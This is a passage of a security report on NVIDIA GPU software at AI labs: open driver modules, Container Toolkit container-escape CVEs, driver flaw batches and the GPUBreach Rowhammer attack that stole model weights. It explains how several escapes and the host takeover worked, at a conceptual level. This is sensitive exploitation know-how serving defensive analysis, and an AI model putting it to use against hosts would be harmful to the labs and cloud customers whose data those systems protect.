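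This showed them that, on an A40 (a data-centre GPU of the Ampere generation), libcuda put the data itself into the command buffer when a program copied less than 24 KiB to the GPU. For larger copies, it wrote only the addresses and left the transfer to a dedicated copy engine. They also compared two versions of CUDA on a recorded sequence of 2,000 GPU operations, which a program can launch with a single call. CUDA 11.8 wrote about 45,000 bytes of commands and took 209 microseconds to launch the sequence, while CUDA 13.0 wrote about 2,200 bytes and took 5.9 microseconds.

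A lab could adapt this method to check what libcuda does with the lab's model weights. If the library copied data to an unexpected address, the copy command would contain that address. The method stops the program at every submission, so it would be suitable for testing but not for permanent monitoring. Yan and colleagues took their own performance measurements with an unmodified driver. Many of the commands they recorded use internal NVIDIA terms that have no public documentation, and they chose not to guess what those terms mean. They conclude that most of the logic behind CUDA operations is still closed.

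Attackers can read the source too. For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues modified the open driver to print the locations of the GPU's page tables and found that the driver packs them into 2 MB regions, which helped them aim their attack. On the defensive side, Yan and colleagues cite studies of NVIDIA's confidential computing and a method for finding traces of malicious GPU activity in the driver's records.

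### Nouveau and Nova

Linux has two other open drivers for NVIDIA GPUs, Nouveau and Nova. Neither can currently replace NVIDIA's kernel driver at an AI lab, because NVIDIA's CUDA software does not run on them.

Nouveau, the community-written driver, dates from 2007. Its developers reverse-engineered the hardware, and signed firmware made this much harder. Without the right firmware, Nouveau could not raise the clock speed of newer GPUs, so they ran slowly. Airlie wrote in 2022 that the project was stagnating, with only one full-time developer left after other companies hired the rest.

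Nouveau can now use NVIDIA's GSP firmware, which should help with the clock speeds. According to Phoronix, this is optional for the RTX 20 and 30 series but mandatory from the RTX 40 series onwards. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reported that the first version worked with the firmware from NVIDIA's R535 driver. The interface to the firmware isn't stable, so Nouveau's developers may have to rewrite part of their code whenever they want to move to newer firmware.

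Nova is the intended successor to Nouveau for Turing and later GPUs. Red Hat announced it in 2024, and its developers write it in Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* divides it into nova-core, which handles the hardware and firmware, and nova-drm, which builds on nova-core. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes how nova-core can have the firmware create virtual GPUs for virtual machines with little software on the host, where a crash would do far more damage than inside one virtual machine. It's FOSS's *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15* (2025) predicted that Nouveau would continue alongside Nova, mainly for owners of older GPUs.

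Nova was still at an early stage in mid-2026. On 29 June Krummrich (2026), in *gpu: drm: nova: enable calling into nova-core*, accepted patches that let nova-drm call functions in nova-core, a basic connection between the two halves of the driver. *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* reports favourable comments about Nova's prospects from a visit to NVIDIA, but says the company had not yet made an official statement on Nova's place in its plans. Project Resistor, which provides *Pre-built NVIDIA Open Kernel Modules* for Fedora users, expected Nova to make those packages unnecessary later in 2026, though ordinary Fedora users need much less from a driver than a training cluster does.

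NVIDIA engineers take part in the work. At the *Nova GPU Workshop*, held for kernel developers at the Linux Plumbers Conference, NVIDIA's Alexandre Courbot and John Hubbard led sessions on plans for 2026, and one session covered programming interfaces including CUDA. But the NVIDIA employee who explained the change of default also wrote that the company's closed software could not run on Nouveau, and that they did not know whether it ever would. There is no sign yet that it can run on Nova either.

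If CUDA ever ran on Nova, the kernel code would be easier to inspect. Linux developers would review each change in public, with an explanation attached, instead of receiving a finished snapshot. NVIDIA's current modules can't be reviewed this way because NVIDIA designed them to work across several operating systems and they don't follow the Linux kernel's conventions. But Nova would still load NVIDIA's closed GSP firmware, as Nouveau does.

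### A real gain or a thin open layer?

Two Linux companies praised the opening in NVIDIA's 2022 announcement. Cindy Goldberg of Canonical predicted that the modules would "increase security for Ubuntu users", and Markus Noga of SUSE called the release a milestone for open source. Both companies had a commercial interest in modules that are easier to package, and they were speaking before anyone had much experience with the code.

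Others have stressed how much is still closed. Phoronix called the GSP firmware a downside of Nouveau's progress, because it put more closed NVIDIA code underneath an open driver. Airlie's account supports this view, since he says NVIDIA published the kernel code only after moving the valuable parts elsewhere. NVIDIA is sometimes careful about calling the modules open. Its data-centre installation guide calls them open source, but the R595 notes describe them as "source-published".

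Opening the source helps considerably with accidental flaws in the kernel driver, because a lab can now look for them, fix them itself and control exactly which code it loads. But a lab that installs NVIDIA's compiled modules and never examines the source relies on other people to find the problems.

The open kernel modules are much less help against deliberate subversion. Someone who wanted to hide a way of stealing weights in NVIDIA's software would have little reason to put it in the one part that labs can read and rebuild, since the user-mode driver and the firmware can reach the weights too. Labs are unlikely to be able to inspect more of the driver soon, because the NVIDIA employee on the forum did not know of any plans to publish the source of its other parts.

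## How have containers escaped through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and why do such flaws recur?

In 2024, researchers at Wiz found a serious flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit by reading its source code, which is open. The flaw allowed a container escape, in which code in a container gains access to the host machine. From there, the code could reach the weights and credentials of other jobs on the server. NVIDIA has since fixed several more flaws with the same or similar effects.

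Public catalogues list each flaw under a CVE number, which usually starts with the year the number was reserved. Most entries have a severity score out of 10, where 9.0 or more is critical and 7.0 to 8.9 is high. The table lists the main toolkit flaws and, for each, the first fixed version of the toolkit and of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit.

| Flaw | NVIDIA's announcement | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in toolkit | Fixed in GPU Operator |
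|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 (before 1.17.5, only in CDI mode) | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | 26.3.2 |

### Why the start of a container is a dangerous moment

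A container image is a bundle of files and settings, all chosen by whoever built it. The settings include environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. The toolkit has to place the host's device files and driver libraries among the image's files, so a program running outside the container with the host's privileges has to work on files that the image's builder chose.

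In the older arrangement, runc calls NVIDIA's hook as root on the host before applying all the container's restrictions. According to Wiz, the toolkit's installer makes the wrapper that adds this hook the default runtime for Docker, a widely used container service. The hook runs before the image's program starts, so an attacker cannot yet run their own code. But the hook is already working as root with files the attacker may have supplied, and those files can cause it to take unintended actions.

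One source of these flaws is the toolkit's handling of file paths. On the host, a container's file system is an ordinary directory. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. Inside a running container, a link can lead only to files that the container can see, but a host program that follows the same link may reach host files outside the container's directory. The toolkit therefore has to check where each path leads and ensure that the result still holds when it uses the path. If an attacker can change the path in between, the toolkit has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

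Settings, such as environment variables, are the other source. On Linux, some of these variables affect which libraries a program loads, so a root program that accepts them from an image may load code that the image's author wrote.

### The first escape

Companies that host AI models often run different customers' containers on the same GPU, and Wiz's researchers originally wanted to know whether one customer could read another's models or prompts through it. They examined NVIDIA's kernel modules and development tools, then set that work aside when they saw how many opportunities the toolkit offered for a container escape.

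CVE-2024-0132 was a flaw in one of the toolkit's compatibility features. When an image carried a newer libcuda than the host's, the toolkit mounted the image's copy where programs in the container look for it. The toolkit's other mounts brought in files from the host, but this one took files from the image, so the image's author had some control over what a root process on the host mounted.

The toolkit resolved the libraries' paths at the start, in a way that should have kept them inside the container, then mounted the libraries one by one without checking the paths again. Each mount could change where the remaining paths led, so a path that was safe at first could lead to the host's files by the time the toolkit used it. The code also did not check that the entries it found were regular files.

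A successful attack made the host's whole file system readable from inside the container. That alone would expose any unencrypted weights or keys on the host's disks. The attacker could not write to these files from the container, but could still take over the host through the container service. Services such as Docker receive requests through a socket, a special file that programs use to exchange messages, and Linux lets programs send messages through a socket even when the file system is read-only. The attacker could therefore request a new container with full privileges.

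Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fixed version less than four weeks later. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024) credits Andres Riancho, Ronen Shustin and Shir Tamari of Wiz. They also reported a less severe related flaw, CVE-2024-0133, which the UAE Cyber Security Council lists with a severity score of 4.1.

CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) gives CVE-2024-0132 a score of 9.0, while OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives it 8.3, just below critical. OSV's score assumes that the attack is difficult and requires a user to take part, for example by running a hostile image. The second condition doesn't protect a company that lets strangers run their own images on its servers, so the higher score suits such a company better.

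Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and at some of them it allowed a full takeover of a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. This is evidence that the attack worked on real services, though Wiz's account describes research, not theft by criminals. Public exploit code also exists, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator*.

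The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's system for isolating containers more strongly by putting its own layer between a container's program and the host's kernel. gVisor supports NVIDIA's toolkit so that its containers can use GPUs. Wiz confirmed that an attacker could still mount the host's files and directories in a gVisor container. The extra layer didn't prevent this because it restricts the container's program, and the fault was in a host program that prepared the container's files. On some Linux distributions, the last step of the attack, through Docker's socket, did not work with gVisor without changes, so a full takeover is less certain there than exposure of the host's files.

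### An incomplete fix

Wiz initially withheld the technical details to give organisations time to update. NVIDIA's security team then found that the first patch was incomplete. The remaining vulnerability became CVE-2025-23359, which NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced on 11 February 2025. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, it affects all versions up to 1.17.3, including the release meant to fix the original flaw.

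An organisation that installed 1.16.2 on release therefore remained exposed to a variant of the same attack for another four and a half months. Wiz probably reduced the danger by publishing its full explanation only after the second fix.

The second fix removed the risky behaviour instead of adding another check. NVIDIA says that from version 1.17.4 the toolkit no longer mounts compatibility libraries from the container by default. Administrators can restore the old behaviour with a setting, but Wiz advises against this on production systems.

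NVIDIA dealt with two related flaws between these releases. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0134* (2024) describes one that a specially made image could trigger. Links that the toolkit created while a container was starting could lead outside the container's file system. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.0.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 13 January describes CVE-2024-0135, which also involved a specially made image, as an improper isolation flaw. The fix was probably in version 1.17.3, which changed how the toolkit runs ldconfig, the program that refreshes a container's list of libraries. By default, the toolkit now accepts only the host's copy of ldconfig, and it makes a temporary copy in memory before running it on the container's files.

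### The feature returns as a hook

Version 1.17.5 brought back the compatibility feature. A separate hook made the image's newer libraries available, so the toolkit no longer needed the mounts behind the first two escapes. But this hook ran with root privileges on the host and inherited environment variables from the image.

According to Wiz, the prestart hooks that the toolkit had long used run in a clean context, but the new hook was a createContainer hook, which inherits the image's environment variables unless someone configures it otherwise. An image could therefore set a variable that made the root process load a library from the image, and the library's code then ran as root on the host.

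MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) scores this flaw 9.0 and classifies it as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for code in a place an attacker controls. Unlike the 2024 flaw, it did not depend on anything changing between a check and a use. Wiz demonstrated it with a three-line image definition and a small malicious library.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 as part of Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the full exploit method two days later, a much shorter delay than in 2024. Anyone who had not updated by 17 July was running software with a publicly documented exploit. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* also links to an independent write-up. Organisations that could not update immediately could switch off the new hook in the older mode, but they would lose the compatibility feature.

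Versions before 1.17.5 did not have the new hook, yet they were vulnerable if they used CDI, the newer way of giving containers access to GPUs. So at least one other hook in that mode must have had the same fault. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025) likewise refers to "some hooks" used to initialise the container.

NVIDIA's release notes for 1.17.8, the fixed version, don't mention a security fix, so an administrator who read only the notes would have had little reason to update quickly. They do list the addition of a debugging variable to the toolkit's hooks. This may well be the fix, since a hook with its own list of environment variables would normally not inherit the image's.

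Some clusters also had a reason to stay on an older version. Version 1.17.7 caused failures for people who called NVIDIA's command-line tool directly, for example through the container tool Enroot on clusters that use the Slurm job scheduler. NVIDIA recommended that they hold all the toolkit's packages at 1.17.6 until the next release. That release, 1.17.8, included the security fix, so a cluster that never lifted the hold would have missed it.

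The same release fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in the hook that refreshes the library list. A specially made image could make the hook follow a link to a location it should not access. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23267* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 and lists its effects as data tampering and denial of service. It therefore threatens the secrecy of model weights less than CVE-2025-23266, which gave an attacker root access. The entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which found no exploitation.

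Huawei Cloud's *Notice of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit Container Escape Vulnerabilities* (2025) warned users of its container service about both July flaws. Huawei makes its own Ascend chips, but its cloud still had to deal with the same NVIDIA bugs.

### The 2026 flaw

In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, CVE-2026-24260, which could allow an attacker to run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. The public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), gives a severity score of 8.5 and lists no finder. NVIDIA has not publicly said which operation was at fault, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a new mistake or another left over from an old one.

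According to the record, NVIDIA reserved the CVE number on 21 January. Companies often reserve numbers in batches, so this does not establish when NVIDIA learned of the flaw. The fixed version, 1.19.1, was available from late May, almost six weeks before the disclosure. Its original release notes, preserved in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1*, list changes to device discovery and configuration but no security fix.

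Releasing a fix quietly can help because some users update before attackers know to look for a flaw. With open-source software, however, a skilled attacker may spot the repair by comparing the old and new code, while administrators have no particular reason to install it.

Distributors reacted at different speeds:

- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* states that the company's current Linux versions include toolkit 1.19.1. It offers no workaround that meets its standards, which leaves updating as the practical remedy.

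- AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the fix for Amazon Linux to 20 July, 19 days after the disclosure and about two months after NVIDIA's release.

- OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry on a site that collects data on flaws, still listed no fixed version in November. Its AI-generated advice told users to watch for an official fix that had been available for months.

AWS scores the flaw 8.3, slightly below NVIDIA's 8.5, because AWS assumes an outsider who needs a user to take some action, while NVIDIA assumes an attacker who already has a basic account on the system and needs no help from a user. Both companies rate the attack as difficult and its consequences as serious.

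Nobody had publicly reported exploitation by mid-November 2026, according to OffSeq, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records that CISA found none in July. This is only mildly reassuring, because attacks on this type of weakness can sometimes escape logging, according to Red Hat. An organisation that lost model weights this way might never find out how.

### What CDI avoided and what it didn't

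The first flaw did not affect CDI mode, which does not run the faulty code that searched the image for compatibility libraries and mounted them. Podman, a container tool that supports CDI directly, was therefore not affected. Docker was affected when it used the older mode, as were containerd and CRI-O, two container services common in Kubernetes clusters.

In older versions, the July 2025 flaw affected CDI mode but not legacy mode. The table shows which of the three most serious published escapes applied to each mode with its default settings. I assumed that CDI avoided CVE-2025-23359 as well as CVE-2024-0132, because the later flaw came from an incomplete fix for the earlier one.

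| Toolkit version | Older mode | CDI mode |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.16.1 | CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.16.2 to 1.17.3 | CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.17.4 | None of the three | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 | CVE-2025-23266 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.17.8 and later | None of the three | None of the three |

Before 1.17.8, only version 1.17.4 in the older mode was free of all three flaws. An administrator who had switched to CDI in 2024 to avoid the first flaw, and then relied on that switch, was exposed to a different flaw that let containers reach the host.

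NVIDIA made CDI the default in version 1.18.0, which NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.0* dates to October 2025. CVE-2026-24260 affects versions released after that change. Unlike the 2024 record, its public record does not limit the flaw to the older mode, but it doesn't explicitly include CDI either, so clusters that use CDI may not be exempt.

### Compatibility features or the design of hooks?

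The flaws may recur because compatibility features make the host trust the image. This explanation fits the worst cases well. CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 came from the feature that lets an image bring a newer libcuda, and CVE-2025-23266 exposed users of the older mode to a container escape only because NVIDIA restored that feature after version 1.17.4.

NVIDIA had a practical reason to restore the feature. Without it, a program that needs a newer libcuda may have to wait for a host driver update, which can take a long time on a large cluster. Organisations that update their drivers slowly benefit most from the feature, so they are the most likely to keep it on.

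However, the compatibility feature doesn't explain the other flaws. CVE-2024-0134 arose when the toolkit created links during start-up, and CVE-2025-23267 when a hook refreshed the library list. Both steps are ordinary parts of making driver libraries work in a container. CVE-2025-23266 also affected CDI mode before the compatibility hook existed. An administrator who switched the feature off could therefore still have been vulnerable.

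The design of the start-up process explains more. In each flaw whose cause is public, a privileged program used a path, link or setting from the image before the container was fully isolated, and did not control it tightly enough. Such a bug in a root process on the host can give an attacker the whole server, while the same bug in an ordinary program inside the container would give them only that program's rights.

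The same kind of flaw also occurs outside NVIDIA's code. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runc involving mounts or system files that an attacker can redirect while a container is being set up. Two could let an attacker break out when runc mounted something through a substituted link, and the third could redirect access to sensitive kernel files. Container specialists wrote runc, and they didn't have to support CUDA compatibility, so these flaws are good evidence that the task is hard, although they don't excuse each of NVIDIA's mistakes.

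The risk of escape depends on how much of the image a privileged process has to handle and how well the process limits what it accepts, so blaming hooks in general is too broad. The first escape happened in a prestart hook with a clean environment, while the third happened because a different type of hook lacked one. CDI removed one serious flaw by reducing the work that NVIDIA's code did on the image's files, but it kept hooks for the remaining tasks.

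NVIDIA's later changes fit this diagnosis. Version 1.17.7 isolated the library-list hook, although Tenable's range of affected versions shows that this did not fully fix CVE-2025-23267. Version 1.18.0 removed one unnecessary hook by default and let administrators switch others on or off when they generate CDI descriptions. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.1* lists a move to os.Root, a feature of the Go programming language that confines file operations to a chosen directory, which targets the mistake of following a link out of the container.

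Version 1.19.0 had all of these protections and was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-24260. That makes it less likely that a few targeted repairs would end the problem, but the flaw has not been publicly explained, so nobody outside NVIDIA can tell whether any of the protections covered the faulty code or which one failed.

The number of known flaws also depends on how closely researchers look. Wiz began examining the toolkit because AI hosting companies relied on it, found one escape and returned to it the following year. Other programs that run as root on a GPU server may have similar flaws that nobody has searched for as carefully. The toolkit's record is therefore better evidence that this kind of work is risky than that the toolkit is less secure than the software around it.

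Kubernetes user namespaces would be a more thorough remedy, removing the hooks' root privileges on the host, but GPU containers could not use them with version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator.

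## What can an attacker gain through flaws in the driver itself?

A flaw in the NVIDIA kernel driver can let an attacker escape a container even if the Container Toolkit has no flaws. A container with a GPU has access to the driver's device files, so a program inside it can send requests directly to code in the host's kernel. If one of those requests causes the right kind of memory error, the attacker can take control of the whole server.

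### Why every GPU program can reach the kernel

A Linux program communicates with a device by opening a device file and making system calls on it. Each call passes a request number and usually the address of a block of parameters in the program's memory. The kernel hands the request to the device's driver, which reads the parameters and acts on them in kernel mode.

NVIDIA's driver accepts a very large variety of requests. It has to allocate memory, create contexts, build page tables, share memory between programs, partition GPUs and report faults, for several generations of hardware. Most programs make these requests through libcuda, which sends sensible ones. An attacker can bypass libcuda and send requests with sizes, addresses and sequences that it would never produce, and the driver has to reject every harmful one.

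The usual protections do little to stop this. By default, NVIDIA's driver lets every user of a server open its device files. Container runtimes commonly filter system calls, but the standard Linux filter can check only a call's direct arguments, not the parameters stored in memory that those arguments point to. Blocking all requests to the driver would stop CUDA from working.

NVIDIA wrote most of the driver in C, which leaves programmers to track which memory is in use and how big each piece is. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) describes the flaws that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026, several of which are mistakes of this sort. One was a use-after-free, in which the driver kept using memory after freeing it, when the kernel might already have put something else there. Another was an out-of-bounds write, in which the driver wrote outside the memory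 it had set aside. A third was an error in converting a number from one type to another, which could make the driver overflow a buffer.

Kernel memory beside the driver's buffer may belong to any part of the system, including the records of which user each process runs as. An attacker who controls what the driver overwrites can often become root and reach the data of every job on the server.

Of the 13 driver flaws fixed in May, four that affected Linux could let a local user run code and gain privileges. One of the four, CVE-2026-24190, was a missing permission check that let a user operate on GPU resources they had no right to. A flaw of this kind could expose another program's GPU memory without the attacker becoming root, although the public description doesn't specify which resources were open.

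Other flaws were less serious. A third-party program could use CVE-2026-24196 to read data it shouldn't see. CVE-2026-24197 affected Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the feature that splits one GPU into several, and could corrupt data or hang the GPU when someone changed the partitions. An attacker needed no special rights to exploit two flaws in the unified memory module. Cybersecurity Help lists only denial of service for both, while ASCII's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを*, a Japanese news report, lists wider effects for one of them, including code execution. A crash doesn't reveal any weights, but if one server fails, a training run spread over many may have to restart from its last saved state.

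### The record since mid-2025

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches. Successive bulletins came out in October 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, three or four months apart (GamingOnLinux, 2026). The table gives the main batches since July 2025. Its totals include flaws in NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which shares one GPU among several virtual machines.

| Bulletin | Flaws | Highest severity | Linux driver branches fixed |
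|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least 7 | High | Not given in Dell's notice |
| October 2025 | 6 or 9 | High | R535, R570, R580 |
| January 2026 | About 4 rated high | High | R535 at least |
| 18 May 2026 | 15: 13 in the driver, 2 in virtual GPU software | 8.8 (high) | R535, R580, R595 |
| 30 September 2026 | 114: 98 in the driver, 16 in virtual GPU software | 9.9 (critical) | R615 and others |

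The early counts are rough. The July 2025 figure comes from Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025), which covers only the flaws relevant to Dell's PCs. For October 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* counts nine flaws, five of them rated high, but an unofficial copy of NVIDIA's bulletin lists six. The January figure comes from Zuhair's *This NVIDIA GeForce GPU Update Is a “Must Have”*. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) includes R535 among the affected Linux branches.

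Even for the well-documented May batch, sources give three different flaw counts. Cybersecurity Help describes 15, ASCII lists the 13 in the driver (eight high-severity and five medium), and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14.

The worst of the May flaws was CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), it has a severity score of 8.8 and is easy to exploit, requiring only a basic account on the machine and no action by anyone else. It affected data-centre, gaming and workstation cards.

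The press reports could have misled some administrators about which versions were safe. ASCII's list matches the CVE record for data-centre cards. For gaming cards on Linux, ASCII recommends release 580.126.09 or later, but the CVE record lists everything in that branch before 580.159.03 as vulnerable. TechRadar recommends Linux version 590.48.01, which is older than 595.71.05, the release that fixed the newest branch. Anyone who runs gaming cards for development work and followed those articles may still have the flaw.

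Severity ratings for driver flaws can understate the risk on shared servers. Cybersecurity Help gives all 15 May flaws its lowest rating, presumably because the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. That requirement is a real barrier on a PC with one owner, but everyone with a GPU job on a shared server already meets it. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, rated the same batch high and considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members.

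There is no public sign that anyone has used CVE-2026-24187 in an attack. CISA recorded no exploitation in May, and in October GCVE reproduced a statistical forecast of about a 0.2% chance of exploitation over the following 30 days. Such forecasts are based on detected attacks, so they predict widespread abuse better than a single careful theft from one company.

### From 15 flaws to 114

The number of driver flaws per batch rose from 13 in May to 98 in September. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 high severity and 35 medium. The 98 flaws affected components such as the firmware and the kernel-mode parts of the Windows and Linux drivers, and included out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors, integer overflows and faulty access controls.

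There appears to be no public explanation for the jump. NVIDIA rated eight of 13 driver flaws high in May (62%) and 63 of 98 in September (64%). The May sample is small, but the similar proportions suggest that the jump didn't come from NVIDIA starting to list minor bugs that it used to fix without announcement.

The number of published flaws rose across NVIDIA's other products too. stack.watch, a site that tracks such flaws, lists 34 for all NVIDIA products in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to late November. Without the whole September batch, the 2026 figure would still be 304. The site is unreliable about individual products, since it lists only one flaw for the Container Toolkit, but the yearly totals don't depend on which product it assigns each flaw to.

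AI tools are a plausible cause. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, OpenAI used AI agents to search the Linux kernel's more than 40 million lines of source code. The agents produced over 2,300 candidate flaws within 12 hours, and other agents reproduced 1,724 of them. After removing duplicates and false positives, OpenAI had 948 distinct flaws that could let a user gain privileges, at a cost of about $1.21 million in computing credits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* also links a near-record number of kernel flaws to AI bug hunters and quotes maintainers who call themselves "completely overwhelmed".

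None of this links AI to the September batch. NVIDIA distributes its kernel modules separately from Linux, so OpenAI's search of the Linux source presumably didn't cover them. NVIDIA's acknowledgements page credits some flaws to a team at the Chinese company Tencent and its "Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine", but those credits predate September, and nothing connects them to the driver.

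The firmware flaws are a small clue that at least part of the search happened inside NVIDIA. NVIDIA's engineers have the firmware's source and can search it much faster than outsiders can, with or without AI. A large internal review would also fit a batch that covers Windows, Linux and firmware. This is a guess, and the credits in future bulletins may settle it.

If the rise came from NVIDIA clearing a backlog, later batches should shrink. If it came from better tools for finding flaws, attackers will also be able to run those tools on the published kernel modules to look for flaws NVIDIA missed.

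A lab that installed the May fixes immediately probably spent the summer running a driver with dozens of serious flaws that weren't yet public. The Linux total is lower than 98, because some of those flaws presumably affect only Windows and recent releases may have introduced some of the others.

Few new driver flaws have come out since. stack.watch lists none among NVIDIA flaws published from 13 October to 17 November. A 24 November bulletin covered ten flaws, one critical, but Security NEXT reports that it applies to NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX products, which are small computers for robots and industrial machines. At the usual pace, the next batch of driver flaws would come out in early 2027.

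On 3 November NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in its job scheduler Slurm, which is common on large training clusters. According to stack.watch's list, one was a memory error in a Slurm process running as root, and another could let a user reach servers outside their own job. An attacker on a Slurm cluster might therefore gain the same control of a server as through a driver flaw, even if the driver is fully up to date.

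### Flaws in the virtual GPU software

The only critical flaw in the September batch, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux, not the ordinary driver, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives it a score of 9.9.

The Virtual GPU Manager is the part of the virtual GPU software that runs on the host. A customer may fully control their own virtual machine, including its kernel, so they can send the manager any input. An attacker who corrupts the manager's memory has a way around the hypervisor. The October 2025 batch included a flaw that could let a hostile virtual machine make the manager use an uninitialized pointer. NVIDIA listed code execution among the possible results.

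Subtracting the driver's figures from the September totals leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium flaws in the virtual GPU software. That makes 14 of the 16 high or critical, compared with about two-thirds of the flaws in the driver.

These flaws threaten clouds that rent out fractions of a GPU and companies that split GPUs among their developers. A server that runs containers directly, or passes whole GPUs through to a virtual machine, doesn't need the virtual GPU manager. Large training jobs use whole GPUs, so the critical flaw probably affects few of the servers that train frontier models. But Lin and colleagues expect virtual GPUs mostly on server-class cards, so a lab that runs smaller services on shared data-centre GPUs should check whether it uses the manager.

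### GPUBreach and the driver's trust in the GPU

TechRadar reports that NVIDIA credited researchers from Seoul National University and the security firm Binarly with finding some of the May flaws. The most detailed public account of an attack on the driver's design is GPUBreach, in which Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto used an ordinary CUDA program to gain root access on the host.

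Lin and colleagues targeted the GPU's page tables, which are stored in the GPU's own memory. The driver doesn't let programs write to their page tables, but Rowhammer can change memory without writing to it. They placed an entry from one of their own program's page tables where they could flip a bit in it. The altered entry pointed to another of the program's page tables, so the program could edit that table like ordinary data. This gave it access to all of the GPU's memory.

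The main difficulty was getting the tables to the right place. Lin and colleagues studied the published kernel modules and used a timing effect to detect when the driver had created a new group of tables.

With that access, they stole model weights, as well as secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker's and victim's programs took turns on one GPU, but did not have to share a container or an owner.

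The attack on the host used a different weakness, in how the driver handled messages from the GSP. When the driver copied a message from their shared memory, it relied on a count in the message to decide how much to copy. Lin and colleagues made the GPU write a false count, so the driver copied too much and overwrote its own data elsewhere in the kernel. They turned this into a write of their choosing and used it to give their program root privileges. The IOMMU could not prevent this because the driver itself overwrote the memory.

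The driver also trusts values from the buffer in which the GPU reports memory faults. It reads more than a dozen of them and uses some to calculate addresses. The source code includes checks on some of these values, but only for debugging builds, and the compiler removes them from the version that NVIDIA releases. Someone reading the source could easily assume that the checks protect a running server.

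The part of the attack that takes over the host worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The latter was the fixed R580 release in the October 2025 bulletin, according to heise's list, so a server that was fully up to date that month was still vulnerable. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and write that NVIDIA said it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. That would help with the bit flips but wouldn't correct how the driver handles messages from the GPU. It is unclear whether a later release has fixed this.

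Some other companies' drivers also trust devices too much or mishandle programs' requests. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary apps took over phones through bugs in the drivers for ARM's and Qualcomm's graphics processors, and work showing that malicious plug-in devices could attack a computer's operating system with the IOMMU on. A lab that replaced NVIDIA's GPUs with another company's would still need to check how that company's driver handles data from the chip.

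### How far GPUBreach applies to frontier clusters

Lin and colleagues carried out the full attack only on the RTX A6000, with error correction switched off. Error correction detects and repairs small numbers of flipped bits. The RTX A6000 has GDDR6 memory, but frontier clusters mostly use cards with HBM, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated attack on those cards.

It is realistic to assume that error correction is off on the cards studied, since two unnamed cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. On cards with this type of memory, error correction uses about 6% of the capacity and reduces speed by up to 10%. The attack as built doesn't work when error correction is on.

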